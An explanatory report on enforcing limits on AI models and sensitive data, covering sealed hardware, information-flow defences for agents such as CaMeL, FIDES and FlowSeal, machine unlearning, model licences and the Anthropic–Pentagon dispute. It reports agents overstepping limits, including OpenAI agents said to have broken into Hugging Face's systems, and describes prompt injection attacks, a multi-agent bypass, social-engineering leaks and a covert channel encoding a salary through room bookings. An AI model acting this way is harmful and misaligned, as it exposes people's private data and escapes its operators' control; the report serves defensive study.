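Later researchers pursued a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody should be able to tell which of them a scrambled version came from. Garg and colleagues proposed the first candidate method in 2013, and in 2020 Jain, Lin and Sahai built one whose security rests on well-studied assumptions. A method that meets this goal hides about as much as any method could for a program of that size, but it doesn't guarantee that a model's weights will be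 hidden. The methods are also far too slow for this purpose. Early implementations took hours to protect a program that did little more than check a very short password.

Even perfect obfuscation couldn't enforce some rules. A program can't limit itself to five uses, because the recipient can copy the whole program before the first use and start again with the copy. Only hardware that resists copying, or a server the recipient doesn't control, can enforce such a limit.

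### Chips that demand a licence

Some researchers want AI chips to enforce the rules themselves. In one version, the chip runs only models with an approved digital signature. A 2024 RAND report describes another version, in which the chip needs a licence that expires after a certain amount of use. If nobody renews the licence, the chip slows down or stops. A 2025 proposal called FlexHEG adds a separate security processor that checks whether the rules are being followed, and a casing that disables the chip if it detects tampering.

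A rule built into the chip would limit the machine, so it would still apply to weights that had leaked years earlier. That would be valuable for open-weight models, whose copies nobody can recall. But the chip would have to refuse everything except signed models, because users could get around a list of banned ones with a trivial change to the weights. A clinic would then need permission to fine-tune a model, and somebody would have to decide who gives it. Millions of chips without any such check would also remain in use for years. The check also couldn't detect a user's purpose, so it couldn't enforce a ban on military use.

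The closest commercial precedent is discouraging. In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and halved its speed, so that more cards would go to gamers. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit on one type of card. By May 2022 a mining company had restored the full speed. These cards had no tamper-resistant casing and the mining software was widely available, so a purpose-built system could do better. But the limit only had to recognise one well-known calculation, which is much easier than telling permitted AI work from forbidden work.

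No major maker is known to sell an AI chip that blocks unlicensed models. Most political attention has gone to a simpler function, checking which country a chip is in. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring this check for export-controlled chips. That August, Nvidia publicly argued against "kill switches" and backdoors in its products, shortly after Chinese regulators questioned it about alleged ones. By December 2025, it had developed optional software that lets customers check where their chips are. Nvidia's objection has some merit, because anyone who stole the key to a kill switch could shut down hospitals and banks as well as AI companies.

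### The answer still comes out

A sealed chip hides the weights and the data while it works, but a doctor who asks the model a question must be able to read the answer and can therefore copy it, as with the analog hole. A rival that can't extract the weights could still collect the model's answers and train its own model on them. A sealed program can at least limit how many answers it gives and stop when the contract ends, which an unsealed copy of the weights can't do.

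For patient data, this makes the choice of program as important as the strength of the hardware. A program allowed to release only an appointment time reveals much less than one that summarises the whole record. But a clerk who sees that a neighbour is due in the cancer clinic on Tuesday has still learned something sensitive, and the chip can't undo that, however well it protected the record.

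## Can an AI agent be given sensitive data and held to limits on its use?

An AI agent can be given sensitive data and held to many kinds of limits on its use if the data's owner also runs the software that connects the agent to the outside world. That software can check every email or file before it leaves and block any that break a rule, whatever the model wrote. If another party runs the software, the owner has to rely on that party's promises or on sealed hardware.

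### Who runs the software around the model?

A language model only produces text, so it can't send an email by itself. It can write a request to use a tool, such as "send this message to this address", which a separate program, the runtime, carries out or refuses. Rules in the runtime work even when the model makes a mistake or someone has tricked it.

A hospital that wants an AI agent to schedule appointments could set it up in three ways:

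| Who runs the model | Who runs the runtime | What the hospital can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | The hospital | Rules on everything the agent sends out |
| An AI company | The hospital | The same rules, but the AI company receives everything the model reads |
| The scheduling company | The scheduling company | Nothing after the handover, unless sealed hardware proves which program is running |

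With a hosted model, every question the hospital sends already releases data. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) treats this step as a disclosure that needs its own permission. When the scheduling company runs everything, a better-designed agent doesn't help the hospital, because the company can switch off the checks, just as it could with sticky policies.

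Even a hospital that runs everything itself has to make sure that the agent can't get around the runtime. An agent with free use of a command line might find a route to the internet that no rule covers. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) mentions that in 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents exploited a vulnerability to break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A runtime for capable agents therefore has to withstand deliberate attacks as well as mistakes.

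### How information-flow control works

**Information-flow control** means labelling data and tracking the labels through a computation, so that restricted data can't reach forbidden destinations. Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics in 1976, and it has since been applied to AI agents.

Suppose a human resources (HR) manager asks an agent to compare the company's salaries with market rates. The agent reads the payroll table and a public web page.

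1. **Label the sources.** The payroll table's label says that only HR staff may read it and that its contents are trusted. Anyone may read the web page, but its contents are untrusted because a stranger could have written them.

2. **Combine the labels.** The agent writes a summary after reading both sources. The runtime gives the summary the stricter part of each label:

   readers(summary) = HR staff ∩ everyone = HR staff

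   trust(summary) = untrusted, because one source is untrusted

   The runtime doesn't look at the wording, so a paraphrase of the payroll table gets the same label as a copied row.

3. **Check what leaves.** Suppose the web page contains a hidden instruction to email all salaries to an outside address. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. If the model obeys, the runtime compares the address with the list of permitted readers and blocks the email.

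4. **Allow exceptions.** The manager now wants to publish the average salary in each department. These averages come from the payroll table, so the runtime would block them too. The company therefore adds a rule that permits the release of any departmental average over at least ten people. Authorising such a release is called **declassification**.

Trusted code has to calculate the average. If the runtime accepted any number the model labeled an average, the model could release one person's salary under that label.

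Two permitted averages can together reveal one person's data, like the two HIV counts the clinic published. If the 11 people in a department earn $62,000 on average, and the average falls to $60,000 after Anna leaves, her salary was 11 × $62,000 − 10 × $60,000 = $82,000. The company therefore has to keep track of earlier releases or add noise to the averages.

The whole method depends on correct labels. If someone has pasted salaries into an unlabelled document, the runtime will treat them as ordinary text.

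### CaMeL: planning before reading

Prompt injection works because the same model reads untrusted text and decides what to do next. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, splits these jobs between two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the task in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts facts from it, but can't use tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records before every tool call.

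In the payroll example, the planning model never sees the web page, so an instruction hidden there can't add an email to the plan. But the instruction can still cause the quarantined model to report a false market rate. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), the design guarantees that untrusted data can't create new branches in the program, though it can influence which of the planned branches the program follows. Separate policies restrict where the data may go.

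Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, with attacks hidden in the data. CaMeL has been consistently secure, but the share of tasks it completes depends heavily on the model and on who runs the test:

| Test of CaMeL | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| With OpenAI's o4-mini-high | 63% (banking) to 81% (office) | 1 of 963 |
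| With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1% (travel) to 54% (office) | 0 of 963 |
| Rerun by a rival system's developers | 30% overall | 0 of 629 |

The first two rows come from figures reprinted in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), and the third from *SecureClaw* (2026). In another rerun, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that turning on CaMeL's policies halved its completion rate on banking tasks to 37.5%. Both reruns appear in papers that promote competing systems, whose developers had less reason to tune CaMeL well. Still, the loss of usefulness does seem to be large, at least with older models.

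CaMeL also uses more tokens than an agent with no defence. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median task.

### FIDES: hiding only what is necessary

A task is hard to plan in advance if the next step depends on what the agent reads, as in "check my last three emails and, if one asks for a meeting, add it to my calendar". *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a more flexible design from Microsoft.

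A FIDES agent chooses its steps one at a time, like an ordinary agent. When a tool returns data that would make the conversation's label stricter, the runtime stores the data and shows the model only a name for it, such as "email 1". The model can pass the email on without reading it, or have an isolated second model answer a narrow question about it, such as whether it asks for a meeting. A yes-or-no answer has almost no room for a hidden instruction, so a policy can let the agent act on it.

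Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75 | 70 | 99 | 93 | 84 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37 | 73 | 38 | 20 | 42 |
| FIDES with checks | 59 | 41 | 53 | 48 | 50 |

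152 attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent and none against FIDES with its checks on, after Costa and colleagues corrected three cases that the benchmark had scored as successes. FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points with o1, an early reasoning model. Both models are now old, and the restrictions would probably reduce newer models' performance less.

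The security result follows partly from how the test was set up. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, but a real company has no list of future attacks. The test shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not how often a company would get the labels right.

FIDES guarantees that protected data can't flow directly to a forbidden destination, but it doesn't prevent the agent from making mistakes within the rules. In one task, the agent was supposed to change a password if it saw a suspicious transaction. It couldn't see the transactions' descriptions, so it treated a large amount as suspicious and changed the password. This broke no rule, because the amounts were trusted data. Costa and colleagues did not measure the system's overhead, but they note that the extra queries to the second model add delay and use more tokens.

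Zhou and Zhang raise a good objection to trusting an answer just because it is short. A single yes or no to "is this draft approved for external release?" can decide whether confidential data leaves the company. The runtime also needs to identify who has the authority to give that answer.

### Data Flow Control: rules inside the database

Agents often get company data by writing database queries. Researchers at Columbia University want the database itself to enforce rules on the results, so that the rules apply to every agent and employee who uses it. An early version in Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, could withhold from public users any result based on fewer than three people. Summers (2026), in *Data Flow Control*, developed the idea into a fuller rule language. The payroll rule would look roughly like this:

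SOURCE Payroll

CONSTRAINT COUNT(DISTINCT Payroll.employee_id) >= 10

ON FAIL REMOVE

If the agent asks for the average salary in each department, a program called Passant rewrites the query before it runs. The new query also counts the employees included in each average, removes departments with fewer than ten, and returns only the remaining averages to the agent.

Summers tested Passant on TPC-H, a standard set of business queries, in five database systems. On average, it added almost no time to a query. Older methods, which record the full origin of every result, can slow a query by anywhere from 20% to a factor of 10,000. Passant also handled a million rules of the same type. If each employee sets a minimum group size, for example, the database only has to check the largest.

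These tests measured the speed and correctness of the rules, not how many tasks an agent could complete. The guarantee covers only one query at a time, so someone could still calculate Anna's salary from two permitted averages. Summers and colleagues list rules that cover several queries as an open problem. Once a result has left the database, another system, such as FIDES, has to track it. Data Flow Control would work well as the declassification step for such a system because it can decide which averages are safe to release.

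### Can someone talk an agent into sharing?

An outsider may get private data from an agent without hiding any instructions, simply by making a request that looks harmless. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, published in September, studied this with scenarios such as one in which an agent knows a man's mental health diagnosis and his ex-wife wants to find it out. The agent's instructions told it to verify identity and obtain consent before it answered any request for information. Three approaches got around this:

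- The ex-wife shares a document and asks the agent to fill in its section.
- She sends a list of true and invented facts and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The agent writes nothing private, but the entries it leaves reveal the truth.
- She asks the agent by email to reply only "completed", while a shared page asks it to write down the details.

The agent often failed to recognise these as requests for information, so it never began the checks. FlowSeal, the researchers' system, instead makes the runtime check everything the agent writes to an outsider.

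| Attack | Private items leaked with instructions alone | Private items leaked with FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in a document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Deleting wrong entries | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Splitting the request | 43.8% | 2.2% |

FlowSeal raised the cost of a run from $0.092 with no defence to $0.109, and increased the delay by 37%. Agents using it completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, close to the 75.9% of the best alternative. In a small test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, it cut leaks from the deletion attack to zero, compared with 34.7% under another recent defence.

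However, none of these ordinary tasks required the agent to share anything private. In a separate test where the person concerned was willing to consent, agents with FlowSeal shared only 32.7% of the records they were supposed to share, compared with 61% to 86% for agents with other defences. This is a serious weakness for a scheduling agent, which must send the right patient's details to the right clinic.

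FlowSeal also relies on a separate language model for its hardest decision, which is whether to label outgoing text "safe" or "blocked" after comparing it with the private records. When Shim and colleagues replaced this model with a rule that allowed everything, leaks in the document attack rose to 24.9%. When they used a rule that blocked everything, the agent completed no ordinary tasks. The attacker can't prompt the model directly, which helps, but paraphrased information can still get past it. The mathematical guarantee therefore holds only when the model's label is correct.

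### Do the rules survive when agents work together?

Companies often divide a task among several agents. Suppose the HR agent gives its salary summary to a second agent that sends emails. If it passes on only the text, the second agent's runtime won't receive the restriction that the summary is for HR staff alone.

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that CaMeL's protection can fail in this way. They connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. An instruction hidden in the database told the agents to email the data to an outsider. The database agent and the coordinating agent correctly treated this instruction as data. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which took the whole message as its user's instructions and sent the email.

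The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels and passing the security records along with the data. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the fix. An attacker who knew about the gap could probably succeed more than 0.2% of the time against the unfixed version. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, but the drop was modest for the strongest models.

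Zhou and Zhang describe a similar loss when a rule passes from one program to another. Suppose a user allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then gives the agent a general permission to send email. The mail service checks that permission, finds it valid, and would just as readily send a different document to Bob. To avoid this, the system has to satisfy a simple condition:

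actions the system allows ⊆ actions the user approved

Zhou and Zhang suggest that every tool come with a description of what data it can send and to whom. The runtime could then compare this description with the user's rule. Someone would have to keep these descriptions current. If an update makes a summarising tool forward its text to an outside service, the old approval no longer covers what the tool does.

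Numerical limits can also fail when agents delegate. If an agent may read a record five times and gives the task to two helpers, each with the same limit, the helpers can read it ten times in total. They need a shared counter that reserves each read before it happens.

### Labels that spread too far

Once the HR agent has read the payroll table, a cautious runtime restricts everything the agent writes afterwards, even a lunch invitation. Researchers call this **label creep**.

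Gregory and colleagues simulated how sensitive-data labels spread among agents in November 2026, without using a language model. They generated 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each and counted the calls that introduced sensitive data or came after the agent had received some. With five agents and four sensitive tools, sending all messages through a central coordinator raised the share of such calls by about five percentage points compared with direct communication. Using more agents limited the spread of labels but gave the company more connections to monitor, up to 190 among 20 agents compared with up to 10 among five. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also limited the spread.

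Even the best arrangement couldn't stop the spread, so Gregory and colleagues concluded that systems need declassification. Their figures don't show how many tasks would fail, because a runtime may still allow many calls that involve sensitive data.

More precise labels would help, but a model mixes everything it reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists deciding which parts of that text to label separately as an open challenge. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced each tool call and removes the labels of the others. On an agent using the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels but missed a real flow of data in 3.9% of episodes. At that rate, an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day would make such an error in about 390 of them, which may be acceptable for internal memos but hardly for diagnoses.

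### What the labels miss

An agent can reveal information through its actions as well as its words. Suppose it reads Anna's salary and then books one of eight meeting rooms on a public calendar. The choice of room can carry three bits of information. A salary of up to $262,143 can be encoded in 18 bits, so six bookings could reveal it to the dollar. An agent is unlikely to do this unless it is trying to leak the salary.

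FIDES doesn't prevent such leaks. Costa and colleagues say a complete defence would essentially require forbidding every publicly visible action after the agent has read something secret. CaMeL has a related problem. Its plans are Python programs, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that errors can change the path a Python program takes, which makes strong guarantees about information flow hard to provide. For example, if a plan stops with an error whenever a salary is above $100,000, anyone who sees it stop learns something about the salary.

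An agent's purpose in using data is somewhat easier to check than an employee's. The user's request is in writing, and a reviewer can read a CaMeL plan before it runs, much as outsiders can read the code that researchers run on OpenSAFELY. But the same action can serve different purposes. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which tested limits on agents whose model an attacker controls, lists 14 cases in which the attack used the same type of action as the real task, such as changing a scheduled payment.

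A narrower rule that fixes the payment's recipient and amount can prevent many of these attacks. A hospital can replace "for scheduling only" with a rule that the agent may send only appointment times, and only to listed clinics. But the runtime still can't determine whether the HR manager wants the salary comparison in order to raise salaries or to choose whom to dismiss.

### What should an agent remember?

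Many agents keep notes between conversations. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, warns that information an agent saves in one user's session can appear in another user's session. Of the controls the survey compared, only information-flow control addressed both this leak and the combining of harmless details into a sensitive fact.

For this to work, the runtime has to save each note's label with the note. But permanent memory makes label creep worse, since an agent that remembers the payroll table may never again be allowed to write to outsiders. Memory also complicates deletion, because a rule to delete a patient's record after 30 days should also cover the agent's summaries and its search index. These indexes often store text as lists of numbers called embeddings, and Lahjouji and Colaco note that attackers can turn embeddings back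 into text.

A runtime could link every note to its sources and delete them together. A simpler design gives each client or task a separate memory and erases it when the work ends. The agent loses some useful experience, but the company doesn't have to trace a fact through years of notes.

Some memory is useful for enforcement. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called GAAP that keeps a history of what an agent has disclosed across tasks. A record like this could help a runtime detect that a second departmental average would reveal Anna's salary.

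### Can a model unlearn what it learned in training?

Information-flow control becomes very coarse once someone trains a model on sensitive data. If the company fine-tunes a model on the payroll table, the salaries influence a huge number of weights, and nobody can label the part that came from Anna's. The only safe label would restrict the whole model, and everything it writes, to HR staff.

**Machine unlearning** is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. The most reliable method is to retrain the model without the data, but doing this for a large model every time someone asks for deletion is too expensive. In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into parts and training a separate model on each. With 20 parts, deleting one record means retraining only one model. But each model learns from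 much less data, which makes this a poor fit for large language models.

Methods that need less computation adjust the existing weights until the model stops giving the unwanted answers. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that they often hide knowledge without removing it. In a 2025 conference paper, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested methods meant to preserve a model's general usefulness. They reported that the treated models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83% after the researchers compressed the weights to four bits each. Companies routinely compress models this way to save memory, so the knowledge could return without anyone attacking the model.

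Further training can also restore knowledge that a developer tried to remove, as the experiments on open-weight models showed. Those experiments dealt with knowledge of whole subjects, and a model may retain very little of a single patient's record. But it is hard to prove that the record is gone, because a better extraction method might succeed even after many attempts have failed.

These weaknesses matter less for a hosted model, since outsiders can't retrain or compress its weights, but they matter a lot if the data owner distrusts the company that holds the weights.

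If training is necessary, a company can fine-tune a separate copy of the model and later delete that copy. It can also use differential privacy during training to limit how much the model learns from any one passage. Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in 2025, with differential privacy, but it performed only about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Payroll or patient records are usually better kept in a database where the agent can look up what it needs, because the owner can then change or delete a record without changing the model.

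## What can licences, contracts and courts do once the copy is gone?

When software and hardware can't make a recipient follow a rule, the provider can still turn to the law. Courts are better than technical methods at judging purpose. A program can't tell whether a clerk opened a file for billing or for marketing, but a judge can make the company hand over its emails and have the clerk questioned under oath. But a court acts only after a breach has come to light, and only if some legal right applies to the person responsible.

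### How a licence should reach later recipients

A licence is permission to use a work, usually on conditions. Suppose a developer releases a model on condition that nobody uses it for surveillance. A clinic fine-tunes the model and posts its own version online, and a start-up builds a product on the clinic's version. The developer has never dealt with the start-up, so the developer's terms can reach the start-up only through the clinic.

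Meta's Llama licences put duties on anyone who passes the model on. The clinic would have to include a copy of the licence, display the words "Built with Llama", and begin its model's name with "Llama". The licence includes an acceptable use policy that bans military use and espionage, among other things. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out need separate permission from Meta.

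Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) are more explicit about later recipients. One of them, OpenRAIL-M, came with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. Anyone who shares the model must include the same use restrictions in their agreement with the next recipient. The licence also treats a model trained on the original's outputs as a derivative, so on paper the restrictions apply to distilled models too.

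If the clinic leaves the terms out, it has broken its licence, but the start-up has never agreed to those terms. The developer would have to argue that the start-up needed its permission anyway, which is true only if copyright or a similar right protects the weights.

Even a clear ban can fail to stop a recipient in another country. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had built a military chatbot on an early version of Meta's Llama model. Meta called this use unauthorised, but it had no way to take the weights back.

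By 2026 several leading developers had dropped use restrictions. DeepSeek had attached a list of forbidden uses to its earlier models, but it released R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025 and expressly allowed people to distil it. Alibaba moved its largest open Qwen models to the Apache 2.0 licence with Qwen3 in April 2025. Google's terms for its earlier Gemma models had reserved a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", which Google would have had difficulty exercising over a file on someone else's computer. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 in 2026.

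The MIT and Apache licences allow use for any purpose. They mainly require people who pass the work on to keep the licence text and copyright notices. Familiar terms save customers' lawyers time, which helps a developer compete for users, and developers who chose these licences gave up little that they could have enforced. Some developers still set commercial conditions, as when Moonshot asked companies with very large products built on its Kimi K2 model to display the model's name.

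### How often do licence terms survive?

Many developers don't meet even the simple duty to keep a notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) traced 124,278 chains from a dataset on Hugging Face, through a model trained on it, to an application on the code site GitHub. They then selected the chains in which the dataset, model and application all had a permissive label, such as "MIT", and scanned the files for the full licence text and a copyright notice.

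| | Number checked | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Large organisations did no better. Among 15 of the most-followed publishers on Hugging Face, only 7 of 462 datasets and models had both. Jewitt and colleagues suspect the design of the two sites explains much of the gap. GitHub projects conventionally include a licence file, while Hugging Face treats the licence as a label in the description.

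For the few datasets and models that did have both, they also checked whether the models and applications that used them kept the notice. Models kept the dataset's notice in 16 of 58 cases, and applications kept the model's notice in 121 of 2,104, or just under 6%.

The 6% figure probably overstates how often developers break a licence. Many applications contain only a line of code that downloads the model from Hugging Face, and a developer who doesn't distribute the model may have no duty to copy its notice. The scan would also have missed notices that differed from the original in more than punctuation, spacing or capitals. But the training data is named for only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face, so nobody can trace most chains.

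Jewitt and colleagues warn that people who rely on a licence label alone may have no valid licence. This is a real concern if the uploader didn't own the work. It seems less serious if the owner chose the label, because a court would probably be reluctant to let a developer advertise a model as free and then sue people for using it.

The audit is discouraging for use restrictions. If developers often fail to pass on a short notice, they are unlikely to pass on several pages of forbidden uses, and a recipient who never sees a rule can't knowingly follow it. Earlier audits by Shayne Longpre and colleagues found datasets labelled as allowing more uses than their creators intended.

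### Does anyone own the weights?

To bind people who never agreed to its terms, a developer needs a right that everyone has to respect, usually copyright. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) argues that AI companies probably have no copyright in their models' answers or weights.

The US Copyright Office said in 2023 that it would not register work that a machine produced without human creative control. It compared a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. The model's provider has an even weaker claim to be the author than the person who wrote the prompt. Most providers also give customers any rights the provider has in the answers, though some do so only if the customer obeys their terms. A rival that copies a model's answers therefore probably doesn't infringe any copyright held by the provider.

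Weights raise a similar problem. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but software sets the billions of numbers. US copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, which arguably include weights. Copyright does protect compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers that nobody typed. Henderson and Lemley distinguish the two on the grounds that a compiler translates code written by a programmer, while weights have no human-written original.

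The argument that copyright does not protect a model's answers is strong, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed that US copyright requires a human author. The argument that copyright does not protect the model's weights is less certain. US law requires only a little creativity, and a developer could point to the people who selected the data, wrote examples and judged the model's answers. No US court is known to have decided the question.

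A developer may also have a claim for unfair competition. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court held that a company had competed unfairly by copying the structure and parameters of a rival's model, which turned photos into comics. This kind of claim is much less useful against a hobbyist or a spy agency than against a competitor.

Even copyright in the weights might not be enough to enforce a use restriction. Henderson and Lemley note that breaking a licence counts as infringement only if the broken term is tied to a right that copyright grants, such as the right to copy. In 2010 a US appeals court held that players who used bots in *World of Warcraft* had broken their contract with the game's maker but had not infringed the maker's copyright. Similarly, using a model for surveillance when its licence forbids this could be a breach of contract but not copyright infringement.

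### Can a contract fill the gap?

A contract can cover things that copyright doesn't, because the parties have agreed to its terms. But US copyright law can override state contract claims that would in effect give a company a private copyright. A ban on training rival models could be overridden in this way, because it restricts copying of the model's answers, which copyright probably doesn't protect.

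American courts disagree about how far contracts can restrict the use of data. In 1996 an appeals court in Chicago enforced a ban on the commercial use of a telephone directory sold on disc, although copyright didn't protect the phone numbers. In 2022 an appeals court in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a song lyrics website, that Google had broken its terms by copying lyrics, because copyright law overrode the contract. An AI company's chances of enforcing its terms may therefore depend on where it sues.

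Henderson and Lemley expect bans on competition to fare worse in court than bans on harmful use. That seems right, since a promise not to build weapons concerns conduct and resembles a copyright much less than a promise not to copy text does. There is also less doubt about negotiated contracts. A hospital and a scheduling company that sign an agreement have clearly consented to it, and they can add secrecy duties, which trade secret law may reinforce.

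A contract still doesn't bind people who never agreed to it, but copyright can. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to use Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database to build a legal search tool, but Thomson Reuters refused to license it. Ross then bought training material from LegalEase, a Westlaw customer whose workers had used Westlaw's case summaries to prepare it. In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware held that Ross had infringed the copyright in more than 2,000 of those summaries, even though Ross was not a Westlaw customer. Ross appealed. Thomson Reuters could sue for infringement because human editors had written the summaries, and its claim would probably have failed if a model had written them.

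### Has anyone enforced the terms?

When they wrote their article, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use. Providers had mostly closed accounts instead. OpenAI, for example, banned a developer who had made a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a US presidential candidate. Closing an account works only for a hosted model. After its first Llama model leaked in 2023, Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies, but it gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the requests. The distillation campaigns of 2026 led to bans and government warnings, but no known court judgment.

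The terms may have an effect even without lawsuits. A bank's lawyers may reject a model if its licence forbids what the bank wants to do, whether or not a court would enforce the ban. Open-source software licences also existed for years before courts clearly upheld them. A US appeals court treated their conditions as enforceable in 2008, and Jewitt and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a French appeal court ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay substantial damages. But in both cases people had written the code, so the software makers had copyright, which AI developers may lack.

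A court may answer some of these questions first in a case about data. In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic in a California court, alleging that it had collected users' posts to train Claude in breach of Reddit's terms. Reddit doesn't own the copyright in those posts, so it relies on contract and other state-law claims. An AI company that wants to stop others from training on its model's answers would be in a similar position.

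Henderson and Lemley don't want courts to enforce every term. They argue that private rules can restrict competition and discourage research. While researchers were testing whether image generators reproduced copyrighted pictures, Midjourney's terms warned users that it would "come find You" and collect money if their infringement cost it anything. It removed the passage after researchers complained. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI to forbid. A law would also apply to everyone, including people who never saw the licence. But it would help only with uses that lawmakers agree are harmful, and many developers want to forbid more than that.

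### Why did Anthropic and the Pentagon fall out?

The clearest test of a contractual limit on use came when a government customer no longer wanted to agree to it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Their terms allowed work that Anthropic denied to ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called this prohibition "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic couldn't enforce it technologically and couldn't directly see what the military did with Claude.

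In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI allows new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

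The department believed that the law and accountable officials should set the limits, not a supplier. Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other companies "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Officials also objected that Anthropic had suggested they could call it in real time to ask for an exception. In a statement from AFPI, a think tank that backed the government in court, the lawyer Joel Thayer argued that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

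This is a strong argument against a limit that depends on a phone call during a battle, but a weaker one against a ban agreed in advance, because the department had already accepted both limits and could buy from someone else. Anthropic never disputed the department's right to switch suppliers, and offered to help with the switch.

Hegseth went much further than changing supplier. On 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. In March the department formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", under laws intended to keep saboteurs out of government systems. The department used two such laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

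### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

The department claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Axios' *Anthropic* reports that the company replied in an April court filing that it could not see into a deployed model, had no technical means to control it and had no "kill switch". The California court later accepted this as undisputed. A delivered model doesn't change, and Anthropic can't read the department's prompts. To alter Claude's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers would test before use.

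To show that it couldn't sabotage Claude, Anthropic had to show that it couldn't enforce its own restrictions. If the department had secretly used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only through a leak or a whistleblower, and secrecy rules could have made the breach very hard to prove in court.

In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California. By then the government had backed away from its claim about secret access and argued mainly that it did not trust the company. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had not given the company a chance to respond first. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, one official had written to Anthropic about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's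 Anthropic blacklist*, the government was expected to appeal.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached a different result on 25 September in the case under the second law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The lack of a kill switch doesn't fully address that fear, because a developer could train refusals into a later model before delivering it.

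But the same could be said of any supplier. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas, had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. In California, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models. The remaining difference was that Anthropic had openly refused two uses, and a company planning sabotage would have had good reason not to do that.

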